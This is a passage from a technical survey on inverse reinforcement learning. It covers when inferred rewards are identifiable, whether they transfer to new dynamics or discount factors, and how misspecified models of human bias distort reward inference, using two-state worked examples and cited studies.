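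*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives a more extreme example, also with two states and a reward of 1 in one of them. In the first environment, the agent's action has no effect on the next state. In the second, it has an effect of size β, and only in one state. The two environments pass the rank test for any β above zero. Yet if β is small, both agents choose almost at random, and a reward with the opposite sign explains their behaviour nearly as well as the true one. With β = 0.02, the agent in the second environment takes the action that favours the unrewarded state 49.6% of the time, and under the opposite reward it would do so 50.4% of the time.

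One proposal is to measure how different two environments are by principal angles, which extend the angle between two lines to spaces with more dimensions. Here, each space is the set of hidden changes for one agent. For the pairs in the table, the relevant principal angle equals the angle between the lines.

Similar environments also make the test itself unreliable when the analyst has to estimate the dynamics, because small errors can raise the rank of a matrix. Rolland and colleagues prove that the true dynamics pass the test if the second smallest singular value of the estimated matrix is greater than

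ε √(2|A|) max(γ₁, γ₂)

where |A| is the number of actions and ε bounds the error in each estimated transition matrix. In the two-state world, an error of up to about 0.18 is acceptable for discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, but only 0.04 for 0.9 and 0.8. Since the number of observations needed grows as 1/ε², the second pair requires about 18 times as many.

### Choosing what the agent faces

An experimenter who can choose the environments can avoid an uninformative pair. Amin and Singh study this case for perfectly optimal agents whose rewards depend only on the state. Optimal agents reveal less about their rewards than noisy ones, so the experimenter usually needs more than two environments.

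If any dynamics are allowed, Amin and Singh's method starts with a knockout tournament. The experimenter pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay or switch to the other state in the pair. The agent's choice shows which state has the higher reward. One environment can test all the pairs at once, so the number of candidates for the best state halves with each environment. A second tournament finds the worst state. In every other state, the experimenter then offers the agent a choice between staying there forever and a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. The agent is indifferent when 1 − α equals the state's reward on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and the experimenter finds this α by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. With 100 states, about 20 environments are enough to estimate every reward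 to within 0.01 on this scale.

Amin and Singh call a reward function "identified" when it is known up to an added constant and a positive scale. This is a weaker standard than that of Cao and colleagues, who allow only an added constant. In the two-state world, a single environment is enough to meet the weaker standard, because an experimenter who sees that the agent prefers R can assign 1 to R and 0 to L, though the experimenter still does not know whether a step in R is worth 1 or 100.

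Real experimenters can rarely choose any dynamics they like. When the choice is limited, Amin and Singh recommend picking the environment guaranteed to rule out the largest volume of the remaining candidate rewards. They tested this on simulated 10 × 10 mazes in which the experimenter could only move the walls. One cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. After 25 mazes, the largest error in any cell's reward averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that chose mazes at random. With a single maze, the lowest error was above 5.

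Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) also recover the scale in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that a person brings the same unknown reward to every task, such as a driver's concern for pedestrians, and that each task adds a known reward, such as one for parking. The unknown reward can then be measured against the known one. For example, suppose an experimenter adds a known reward b for every step an optimal two-state agent begins in L. If the agent prefers R when b is below 1 and L when b is above 1, a step in R is worth 1 more than a step in L without the added reward. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven tasks are enough to identify every state's reward up to a constant, with an error of at most 0.01 relative to a reference state, however many states there are.

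They also consider a learner that cannot choose its tasks. It proposes a policy for each task as it arrives, and the person demonstrates the right behaviour only if the policy falls short by more than ε. The learner keeps track of a region, shaped like a stretched ball, that must contain the person's reward, and acts as if the reward at its centre were correct. Each demonstration rules out half of the region, and the learner draws the smallest such shape around what is left. If d numbers describe the reward, the learner makes at most

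2d(d + 1) log(4√d/ε)

mistakes, however the tasks are chosen. No algorithm can guarantee fewer than a number proportional to d log(1/ε). The upper bound can be very large: with 100 states and ε = 0.1, it is about 118,500.

A limit on mistakes does not guarantee that the learner finds the reward. If the learner faces the same task every day, one demonstration prevents all further mistakes, but the reward remains as ambiguous as it was after the first day. Amin and colleagues prove that once no possible task could cause another mistake, the reward at the centre of the region is accurate to within ε, but a learner that cannot choose its tasks cannot ensure that this condition is met.

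Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the active approach to soft-optimal agents whose reward is a weighted sum of known features. The learner has a fixed list of dynamics and can request a demonstration in any of them. It first tries each one in turn to roughly estimate the weights. Then it chooses the dynamics that would reveal the most about combinations of weights it has little information about. By the same logic, a learner in the two-state example that has plenty of data from the agent with a discount factor of 0.9 would choose 0.5 next rather than 0.8.

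After n rounds, the learner's worst loss on any of the listed dynamics is roughly proportional to 1/n, however long the list is. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally good reward. The method is not designed to identify the whole reward, and any combination of weights that none of the listed dynamics can reveal stays unknown.

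### Do the agents share a reward?

All of these methods assume that the same unknown reward is behind every demonstration. This is a strong assumption when the demonstrations come from different people. If their rewards differ, the observer may infer a reward that none of them has.

Suppose the second two-state agent, whose discount factor is 0.5, values being in R twice as much as the first does. Its weights are (2, 0), and its log-odds of heading for R are 1. The observer solves 0.9w₁ + w₂ = 0.9 and 0.5w₁ + w₂ = 1, finds w₁ = −0.25 and w₂ = 1.125, and concludes that both agents dislike being in R, when both like it. The same error would occur if the agents had the same reward but the second had half the temperature.

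A third agent can expose the mistake. If it had a discount factor of 0.7 and the first agent's reward, its log-odds would be 0.7, whereas the inferred weights predict 0.95. After 1,000 decisions from each agent, this gap is about three standard errors. Larger environments allow such checks with only two agents, because they yield more equations than unknowns. In the 100-cell grid, two policies must satisfy 201 independent conditions for any single reward to explain both.

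Checks of this kind cannot detect some differences between agents. If the second agent has the heading reward, it heads for R with probability 0.711, just like the first. The heading reward explains both agents' policies perfectly, so the observer attributes it to both and is wrong about the first. In general, the second agent's reward explains both policies whenever it is the first agent's reward shaped using the first agent's discount factor and dynamics.

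The observer also needs to know how patient each agent is. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) study experts who share a reward but have different, unknown discount factors, and find that the unknown discount factors make the feasible reward set larger. In the two-state example, an observer who knew only that the first agent was more patient could conclude that w₁ was above 0.4, but not how far above.

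If the reward depends on where the agent arrives, r(s,a) is an average over possible arrivals, so it can change with the dynamics even for a single agent. Suppose the agent earns 0.9 for arriving in R, rather than for choosing to go there. When its actions fail two times in nine, heading for R earns 0.7 on average and heading for L earns 0.2. The log-odds of heading for R are therefore 0.5, the same as for an agent that earns 1 for being in R. The two rewards differ by potential shaping, so changing the dynamics cannot distinguish them, but changing the discount factor can.

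Rolland and colleagues suggest observing one agent in an environment that changes over time, which avoids assuming that different agents have the same reward function. An experimenter can also vary the agent's discount factor this way. For example, suppose the agent has a discount factor of 0.9 and learns that each step has a 4/9 chance of being the last. It then discounts rewards by a further 5/9 for each step of delay, which lowers its discount factor to 0.5.

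## Does an inferred reward still work in a new environment?

Observing a soft-optimal agent in one environment determines its reward only up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution. The remaining candidate rewards all give the same optimal behaviour in that environment. However, potential shaping cancels out only at the original discount factor, and the changes made by S′-redistribution average to zero only under the original dynamics. If either the discount factor or the dynamics change, these rewards can lead to different optimal behaviour.

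### Why a small change can be enough

Skalse and Abate prove that if the new dynamics differ from the old ones in even one state, some rewards that fit the data equally well have different optimal policies in the new environment (Theorem 52). The same is true if the discount factor changes, provided that in at least one state the agent's action affects where it goes next (Theorem 54).

Theorems 53 and 55 measure the disagreement on a scale where 0 means that two rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. For either kind of change, the feasible reward set has a diameter of 1 whatever policy the observer saw, so it contains pairs of rewards whose disagreement is arbitrarily close to 1. These results cover optimal, Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal agents.

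The theorems rule out any guarantee that a reward learned at a discount factor of 0.9 will be nearly right at 0.89, because rewards can differ by any amount and still produce the same behaviour at 0.9. Skalse and Abate give the example of an agent that can go to its destination directly or through an intermediate state. Suppose the reward for entering the intermediate state increases by 0.9X and the reward for leaving it decreases by X. At a discount factor of 0.9 the two changes cancel, but at 0.89 they leave 0.01X, which outweighs all the other rewards if X is large enough.

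In the two-state world, a reward of 180 for every step begun in R and −161.1 for every action that leads there produces the usual behaviour at a discount factor of 0.9. Heading for R has an advantage of 0.9 × 180 − 161.1 = 0.9, so the agent does it with probability 0.711. At a discount factor of 0.89, the advantage is −0.9, and the agent heads for L with probability 0.711. This reward now ranks all policies in the opposite order to the true reward, under which the agent still heads for R with probability 0.709.

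Small changes in the dynamics can have the same effect. Suppose attempts to leave L succeed 80% of the time, and a reward includes 1,000 for each success and −4,000 for each failure. These terms average zero per attempt. If the success rate rises to 81%, they average 50, and an agent with this reward will rush to leave. With the signs reversed, they average −50, and the agent will almost never try to leave.

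The theorems describe the worst case over the feasible reward set, so they do not predict how a particular algorithm will perform. For example, algorithms that prefer small rewards would never return 180 and −161.1. The least-squares weights of 0.447 and 0.497 give a predicted probability of 0.710 at a discount factor of 0.89, which is almost exactly right, but 0.673 at a discount factor of 0.5, where the true figure is 0.622.

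Skalse and Abate also show that restricting the possible rewards can remove the problem. For instance, if the reward is known to be non-zero for only one transition, potential shaping cannot turn one candidate into another. But such a restriction helps only if the true reward satisfies it.

### What the reward is attached to

Suppose the two-state agent acts by pressing one of two buttons, "stay" and "move". An engineer then swaps the wiring, so "stay" moves the agent and "move" keeps it in place. The agent knows about the swap.

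With the true reward, the agent still heads for R with probability 0.711. Both states offer the same two destinations as before, and being in R is still worth 1 more than being in L, so the agent presses the other button to reach R.

An observer who inferred the heading reward may have defined it by button, giving 0.9 for pressing "move" in L or "stay" in R. After the swap, both presses lead to L. An agent with this reward makes them as often as before, so it heads for L with probability 0.711. Starting from L, it collects a true discounted reward of 2.60, compared with 6.40 for the agent with the true reward.

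The observer could instead have attached the 0.9 to landing in R, whichever button gets the agent there. This version still works after the swap. The two versions differ only in the rewards they assign to events that are impossible in the original world, such as pressing "move" in L and staying there, so no amount of data from that world could distinguish them. Under the new wiring, those events do happen.

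The table shows the probability of heading for R under each version in several environments.

| What earns the reward | Original world | Buttons swapped | Actions fail two times in nine | Discount factor 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being in R (true reward) | 0.711 | 0.711 | 0.622 | 0.622 |
| Pressing a button that used to lead to R | 0.711 | 0.289 | 0.711 | 0.711 |
| Landing in R | 0.711 | 0.711 | 0.622 | 0.711 |

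The landing reward adds potential shaping based on the state the agent actually reaches. This shaping cancels under any dynamics, so the reward still works in a new environment unless the discount factor changes.

The learner's choice of what the reward may depend on therefore determines whether the reward transfers. A learner that allowed only state rewards would get every column right, because the true reward depends only on the state. If the true reward were instead for pressing those buttons, the same learner would get all three new environments wrong. Skalse and Abate point out that Theorems 52 and 53 no longer apply if every reward has the form r(s,a), because S′-redistribution cannot then occur. But the button reward has this form and still fails after the swap.

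### Predictions on which all the candidates agree

To predict behaviour in one particular new environment, an observer does not need to identify the reward. It is enough if all the remaining candidates lead to the same policy there. Rolland and colleagues give an exact test for an observer who has watched two agents with the same reward. Let B₁, B₂ and B₃ be the matrices of hidden reward changes for the two observed environments and the new one. Every reward that fits both agents gives the right policy in the new environment if and only if the rank of

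[B₁ B₂ 0]
[B₁ 0 B₃]

equals the rank of [B₁ B₂] plus the number of states (Theorem 11). This means that watching a third agent, in the new environment, would not narrow down the reward any further. The condition is weaker than the one for identifying the reward up to a constant, and it can hold when that one fails.

The inferred reward still worked in a new environment in both of Rolland and colleagues' examples with variables that the agent cannot influence. In the windy grid, the reward inferred from four agents was wrong, but the policy computed from it was optimal under a wind distribution that none of them had faced. In the investment model, they observed firms facing productivity shocks of 0.02 and 0.04. This left much of the reward undetermined, yet the test showed that they could predict the behaviour of a firm facing shocks of 0.6.

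Observing an agent at two discount factors in one environment is enough to predict its behaviour at any other discount factor if one action commutes with all the others (Corollary 12). Two actions commute if taking them in either order gives the agent the same chance of ending up in each state. An action that leaves the state unchanged commutes with every other action, so the condition holds for any agent that can wait in every state.

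Economists call predictions about changed circumstances counterfactuals. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, show that the data can determine some counterfactuals without determining the reward. An analyst can make these predictions without justifying a normalisation, such as the assumption that some action has zero reward. Their framework covers changes to payoffs and to the choices available.

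The two-state world has examples of both kinds of prediction:

- **A fixed penalty.** The true reward and the heading reward give the same prediction for the earlier penalty of 1 for every step begun in R. Subtracting the same known amount from two rewards does not change the difference between them, so that difference stays hidden. They even agree on the harm done, since an agent in R loses 6.48 of value under either.
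- **A lost option.** If the agent can no longer leave L, both rewards predict that it will leave R only about once in 8,000 steps.
- **A proportional tax.** Suppose the agent loses half of whatever reward it gets in R. The true reward predicts a probability of 0.611 of heading for R from either state, while the heading reward predicts 0.658 from L and 0.551 from R. The tax falls on different amounts depending on which reward is correct, so the analyst needs to know the reward itself.

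Kalouptsidi and colleagues find counterfactuals of both kinds in a model of firms entering and leaving a market and in an empirical model of agricultural land use.

### Approximate transfer

These tests assume that the observer knows the agents' policies exactly. With a finite number of demonstrations, the observer can still infer a wrong reward from an environment that passes a rank test. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore call a reward ε-transferable to a set of dynamics if, under any dynamics in the set, an agent that plans with it gets a total of true reward and entropy bonus within ε of the best possible. In their example of two nearly uninformative environments, a reward with the wrong sign explains both agents' behavior almost perfectly, but an agent that plans with it in a third environment falls 4.81 short of the best possible total.

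They prove that a reward inferred from two agents transfers to any dynamics if the agents' environments are different enough (Theorem 3.10). Suppose each agent's behaviour is within ε̂ of optimal under the inferred reward. The loss in a new environment is then at most

C ε̂ / sin²(θ/2)

where θ is the second principal angle between the two environments. (The first is always zero, because no environment reveals an added constant.) When the angle is small, halving it roughly quadruples the bound.

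The constant C can be so large that the guarantee is useless at any realistic sample size. For two states, two actions, a discount factor of 0.9, a temperature of 1 and rewards between −1 and 1, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's formula gives a C of more than 10¹⁶. They stress that this is a worst-case bound and that it may be possible to improve it.

Their experiments were more encouraging. They inferred a reward from agents in two grids, one with a north wind and one with an east wind. They then tested it in a grid with a south wind and in a windless grid where they had rotated the direction each action moves the agent. Transfer improved as the training winds grew stronger, and stronger winds also increased the angle between the two training environments.

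A reward inferred from a single agent can transfer to an environment with similar dynamics (Theorem 3.11). The guarantee weakens as the largest principal angle between the old and new environments grows, and it also depends on a bound on how far apart the candidate rewards can be. Theorem 53 doesn't contradict this result because it allows rewards of any size.

Suppose the two-state agent's actions start to fail one time in 100. A reward of 100 for being in R and −89.1 for heading there fits the original behaviour, but an agent with that reward would now head for L with probability 0.711. If the analyst knows that the reward for being in R is between −10 and 10, then under the remaining candidates the agent heads for R with probability between 0.673 and 0.746, and the true probability is 0.707.

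Villin and colleagues divide the loss in unseen dynamics into a part that shrinks with more demonstrations and a part that remains because of what the training environments cannot reveal (Theorem 3.7). They tested several methods on 1,000 unseen sets of dynamics after 100 demonstrations. With evenly diverse training environments, their active method had a worst-case loss of 0.029. With a single training environment, the worst-case loss was 0.18 for inverse reinforcement learning and 0.15 for behavioural cloning, so copying the policy worked slightly better than inferring a reward and planning with it.

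### Planning with an uncertain reward

*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies how errors in an inferred reward affect planning. The paper assumes an anchor, so that there is only one reward to estimate. The obvious method is to estimate this reward in the old environment and then plan in the new one as if the estimate were exact. Any error left in the solution of the old environment's value equation then becomes an error in the reward used for planning.

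The coupled method solves the value equations of both environments together. It is a minimax method, in which one part of the algorithm searches for values that satisfy the equations while another searches for the places where those values violate them most. Solving the equations jointly adds a correction that cancels the direct effect of small errors in the old environment's values, but it does not remove errors from misestimating the dynamics.

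Hao and colleagues compared the methods in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and 8 actions, using 2,500 expert episodes from the old environment and 25,000 ordinary episodes from the new one. At the lowest temperature they tried, coupling cut the mean squared error in the new environment's state values from 83.4 to 6.7, but the policy hardly improved, with regret falling from 0.171 to 0.168. A variant of the coupled method had the same regret even though its reward error was nearly four times as large.

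Neither method can correct a false anchor, so more data would only make an estimate of the wrong reward more precise.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose keeping the whole feasible reward set instead of picking one reward from it. For each possible decision, the analyst finds the largest loss under any reward in the set, then chooses the decision for which this loss is smallest. The size of that loss also shows whether the data are good enough for the purpose.

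Suppose an analyst must choose a policy for the two-state agent at a discount factor of 0.5, and knows only that the reward for being in R is between 0 and 5. The advantage of heading for R could be anywhere between −1.1 and 0.9. Always heading for R could lose up to 2.2 in total discounted reward, and always heading for L up to 1.8. Heading for R 45% of the time limits the loss to 0.99. This is the smallest worst-case loss the analyst can guarantee, although the policy is not optimal for any reward that clearly favours one state.

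Lazzati and Metelli include planning under new dynamics in their framework, but their algorithm, Rob-ReL, solves the simpler problem of estimating how much someone prefers one policy to another. In their experiment, a simulated person called Alice drives along a road and gets different rewards for passing a ball, a square and a triangle. Her true preference for always steering right over always steering left was 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, the rewards consistent with the feedback implied preferences from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL returned the midpoint, 0.2, which could be wrong by at most 0.82, whereas an estimate based on an arbitrary reward from that set could be wrong by as much as 1.64. Since the range included both positive and negative values, the feedback was not enough to determine which policy Alice preferred.

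## What if the assumed model of the agent is wrong?

Most of the results so far assume that the learner has the right behavioural model, but no model of a person is exactly right. People misjudge odds, give in to temptation and act before they have learned what they like. Some errors in the model change only the scale of the inferred reward, while others make the learner infer that a person dislikes something they like.

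### Errors that do no harm

Skalse and Abate consider a learner that assumes the agent follows one behavioural model, f, when it actually follows another, g. The learner sees the policy that g produces from the true reward and returns a reward that would produce the same policy under f. They call f robust to misspecification with g if the returned reward is always equivalent to the true one. Their Definition 7 also requires that f and g differ, that f can produce every policy that g can, and that the returned reward is always equivalent to the true one when the agent does follow f. "Equivalent" can mean that the two rewards have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order.

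Theorems 56 to 59 determine which errors meet each standard.

| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the agent sometimes takes every action and takes the optimal ones most often | A wrong temperature |
| Soft-optimal | No simple description | A wrong temperature |

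Under the optimality model, the learner treats the observed actions as the optimal ones. If the agent ever acts suboptimally, the learner therefore gets the optimal actions wrong.

A wrong temperature does no harm because it only rescales the reward. This is true even if the temperature varies with the reward, as it would for a person who takes more care when more is at stake. But a learner that compares two agents and overlooks a difference in their temperatures can get the sign of a weight wrong, as in an earlier example.

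The Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal models are not interchangeable, even under the weaker standard. Suppose each step in L gives a reward of 0.2, each step in R gives no reward, and R has two identical actions for staying there. An optimal agent stays in L. A soft-optimal agent at temperature 1 leaves L with probability 0.554, because it can act more randomly in R. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality takes the more frequent action to be the better one, so it wrongly concludes that leaving L is optimal.

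### A wrong discount factor

None of the three models is robust to an error in the dynamics (Theorem 62) or the discount factor (Theorem 63), even if the learner only needs the right optimal policies. Theorem 63 assumes that in at least one state, the agent's action affects where it goes next. More realistic models are likely to have the same weakness, because Theorem 62 applies to any model in which S'-redistribution leaves the policy unchanged, and Theorem 63 applies to any model in which potential shaping does.

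The damage is easiest to see with two agents. Knowing both discount factors lets an observer solve for the two weights, w₁ for being in R and w₂ for heading there. Suppose the second agent has a discount factor of 0.85, but the learner believes that it is 0.95. The agent's log-odds of heading for R are 0.85, so the learner solves

0.9w₁ + w₂ = 0.9

0.95w₁ + w₂ = 0.85

and finds w₁ = −1 and w₂ = 1.8. The true weights are 1 and 0. The learner concludes that both agents dislike being in R and go there only because the action of heading there pays so well.

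These weights fit both policies exactly, so more data would not reveal the mistake. The learner's model is also nearly right. With the true weights, it would predict that the second agent heads for R with probability 0.721, and the actual probability is 0.701. But the inferred weights predict badly elsewhere. For an agent with a discount factor of 0.5, they give a probability of 0.786 instead of 0.622.

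The result depends on what the learner believes about the second agent's discount factor.

| Believed discount factor | Inferred w₁ | Inferred w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 0.85 (correct) | 1 | 0 |
| 0.88 | 2.5 | −1.35 |
| 0.92 | −2.5 | 3.15 |
| 0.95 | −1 | 1.8 |

The learner gets the sign of w₁ right as long as it correctly identifies which agent is more patient. Its estimate of the size of w₁ is much more sensitive to errors in the assumed discount factors, because the learner divides by the difference between them.

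Theorems 73 and 74 show that even a tiny error in the discount factor or the dynamics can cause a large error in the reward. No error is small enough to guarantee a disagreement below 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale used in the theorems about transfer. This is again a worst case over all possible rewards, and a correct restriction on the reward can reduce the error. If the reward is known to depend only on the state, the learner can use the first agent alone. Mistaking that agent's discount factor of 0.9 for 0.95 then gives w₁ = 0.95, close to the true value of 1.

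Skalse and Abate also prove that no continuous behavioural model is robust to arbitrarily small errors in the policy (Theorem 72). The proof relies on agents that are nearly indifferent between outcomes. An agent that heads for R with probability 0.501 prefers R, but a slight error could make the probability look like 0.499, which would imply the opposite preference. To avoid this problem, Skalse and Abate suggest excluding rewards that are very close to zero.

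### Inferring the model along with the reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone cannot separate what an agent wants from how rationally it pursues it. If they are right, an observer who doubts the assumed behavioural model cannot infer the correct one from behaviour alone. They describe an agent by a reward and a planner, which is any function from rewards to policies and includes all of the agent's biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the resulting policy and must infer both the reward and the planner from it.

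Suppose an agent in the two-state world always goes to R and stays there. Each of these pairs explains its behaviour.

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Maximises total reward | 1 for being in R |
| Minimises total reward | −1 for being in R |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action that leads to R |
| Goes to R whatever the reward is | 0 everywhere |

Their Theorem 1 states that every reward fits every policy under some planner. The proof is trivial, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output the observed policy. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to help the agent. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, the worst possible policy in the two-state world gets 20 less total discounted reward than the best. Whatever policy a helper chooses, it gets at least 10 less than the best policy under some reward that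 fits the agent's behaviour.

When many explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair of planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running the planner on the reward gives the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy. But a few extra lines turn a program for the policy into a planner that ignores the reward, or into a reward for doing whatever the policy does. These degenerate pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit (Proposition 7). Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner minimise it also takes only a few more lines, so a sensible pair and its opposite are about equally complex (Proposition 8).

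They also argue that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones because it must specify each bias exactly, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People from different cultures disagree about which behaviour is rational, and even the same person can disagree with their own earlier judgement, which suggests that the policy does not determine which behaviour is rational. This part of the argument is a conjecture, but the problem of the opposite pair does not depend on it.

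Program length depends on the programming language, so someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this, but designing such a language would require already knowing the sensible pair. Observing the agent in more environments would not eliminate all the degenerate explanations either. If an engineer swaps the two-state agent's buttons, a planner that always presses the same buttons no longer fits, but a planner with separate instructions for each environment still does, and the opposite pair fits in every environment.

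Armstrong and Mindermann hope that the inference can still be made by adding a few weak "normative assumptions", which do not come from observing behaviour. They argue that people must share some of these, because people often agree when they judge one another's aims and mistakes.

### Learned and measured biases

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a neural network could learn the planner under such assumptions. The paper gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The natural explanation is that the student misjudged the work, but a noisy-rationality model cannot represent a systematic misjudgement.

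They assume that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. This does not rule out the opposite pair, so they also assume either that the observer knows the person's reward in some tasks or that the person is close to optimal. When the observer knows some rewards, they first train the network to predict the person's policies in those tasks. They then hold the network fixed and adjust the rewards in the remaining tasks until its predictions match what the person does there.

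Shah and colleagues found that learning the planner could give better reward estimates than assuming the wrong bias. However, their network only approximated planning, and the approximation reduced accuracy far more than learning the bias improved it. They conclude that, for the foreseeable future, learners will need to combine data with what is already known about human biases.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, took models of bias from psychology and expressed each as a change to one part of the equation for an optimal agent's values. Lowering the discount factor makes the agent short-sighted, distorting the transition probabilities makes it optimistic or overconfident, and transforming the reward makes it averse to losses. They simulated these agents in 20 random worlds, each with 10 states, 2 actions and 64 possible rewards, and calculated how much probability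 an observer would give to the true reward after watching up to 30 steps.

When the observer wrongly assumed noisy rationality, its inference was sometimes worse than keeping the prior. Assuming the right type of bias but the wrong strength was often much better.

Biased agents could also reveal more about their rewards than rational ones if the observer knew the bias. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, Chan and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the driver planned. They measured log loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the true reward. Assigning equal probability to all four rewards gives a log loss of 1.386.

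| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Similarity of inferred and true rewards (1 = same direction) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 |

Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four rewards, so watching them was almost useless for inferring their rewards. Among the more short-sighted drivers, those who cared most about speed went off the road to overtake. The experiment used simulated drivers because nobody knows the true rewards of real ones. For the same reason, researchers who inferred real drivers' rewards with a mistaken theory of bias would have no way to notice the mistake.

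### How accurate does the model need to be?

Theorem 2 of *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that, when actions are continuous, an arbitrarily small error in the human model can make the squared distance between the inferred and true reward parameters more than half its largest possible value. The proof uses a person whose behaviour departs from the model at exactly the actions in the data, which is unlikely in practice.

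Theorem 3 is more optimistic. If θ* is the true parameter vector and θ̃ the inferred one, then

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × D

where D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's policy and the model's, both computed with the true reward. The constant c is the least curvature of the log-probability of any action as the parameters change. The theorem requires this curvature to be positive in every direction.

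The two-state weights do not meet this condition, because they can move along their line without changing the policy. The theorem therefore does not contradict the wrong-discount example, where a divergence of only 0.001 for the second agent reverses the sign of w₁. Hong and colleagues also bound D when the discount factor is wrong, but their formula gives 53 for that agent, so the bound is of little use here.

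In the paper's experiments, the error in the inferred reward was small when the error in the assumed model was small. The experiments used three grids where moves went astray 30% of the time. The agent could stop at a waypoint worth 1 or cross dangerous ground to a goal of unknown, higher value. Some simulated agents underestimated the randomness of their moves, and others discounted future rewards too steeply. The error in the goal's inferred value grew less than proportionally with the divergence between the assumed model and the true one.

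Hong and colleagues then collected demonstrations from 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The learner had to infer the pad's position. The researchers started with a model of a near-optimal player and gradually mixed in a policy trained to imitate the real players. The closer the model came to the real players, the more accurately the learner located the pad.

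These results are encouraging for tasks where only one number is unknown, as in the grids and the game. They do not show what happens when several rewards fit the behaviour, because Hong and colleagues deliberately excluded that problem.

Psychologists continue to develop more detailed models, including models of which parts of a scene people attend to when they plan. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) notes that modeling biases is useful in practice because agents trained without regard to them perform poorly with people, especially in cooperative tasks.

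### Mistaken beliefs

An agent acts on the dynamics that it believes in, which may not be the real ones. Suppose the second two-state agent has a discount factor of 0.9 and its actions fail two times in nine, but it believes that they always succeed. Its log-odds of heading for R are then 0.9, the same as the first agent's. An observer who assumes that it knows about the failures solves

0.9w₁ + w₂ = 0.9

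0.5w₁ + w₂ = 0.9

and finds w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 0.9. This is the heading reward, so the observer concludes that neither agent cares about being in R.

Inferring beliefs and preferences together would at least reveal the uncertainty. Given the two policies, either the agents do not care about being in R or the second agent does not know that its actions fail. An experimenter can determine which is true by adding a known reward. If the reward is a bonus of 1 for each step begun in R, the second agent's log-odds rise by 0.5 if it knows about the failures and by 0.9 if it does not. If it does not know, the observer still needs another agent, such as one with a different discount factor, to find w₁.

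Hong and colleagues report that Siddharth Reddy and colleagues inferred rewards more accurately by also learning what demonstrators believed about the dynamics. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats the agent's whole model of the world as only partly identifiable. It aims to find which actions an agent might take in a changed environment, given all the world models that fit its past behaviour.

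### Agents that are still learning

Beliefs also change as an agent learns. Suppose the two-state agent does not know at first which state is better, so it heads for R half the time. It then learns the true values and heads for R with probability 0.711. If half of the data come from each period, it heads for R 61% of the time overall. An observer who assumes a fixed policy and a state-only reward will infer that R is worth 0.48 more than L, when the true difference is 1.

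*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) analyses two kinds of learner. One is a no-regret learner, which may behave in any way as long as its average loss per step, compared with the best policy, tends to zero. When there is only one state, an observer can guess that the learner's latest action is the best one. If the learner's total loss after T steps is at most f(T), an agent that follows these guesses loses at most 1 + f(T). But no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of the rewards. For example, if a viewer settles on thrillers, an observer can infer that the viewer prefers them to comedies, but not by how much.

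The other kind of learner chooses Boltzmann-rationally according to its current estimates, which converge to the true values. An observer can infer the strength of this learner's preferences from how often it makes each choice, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a bound on the observer's error. With several states, however, the observer recovers the optimal values Q(s,a), not the rewards, so the usual ambiguity about the rewards remains.

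These guarantees require the learner to improve, but some biases prevent this. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li et al., 2026) models a person who repeatedly chooses among options that succeed with unknown probabilities. Suppose the person fails to notice half the successes. Options that succeed 80% and 40% of the time then seem to succeed 40% and 20% of the time. An observer who sees only the choices cannot distinguish this person from an unbiased one whose options really succeed 40% and 20% of the time (Theorem 4.3). An observer who also knew the real success rates could rule out the unbiased explanation.

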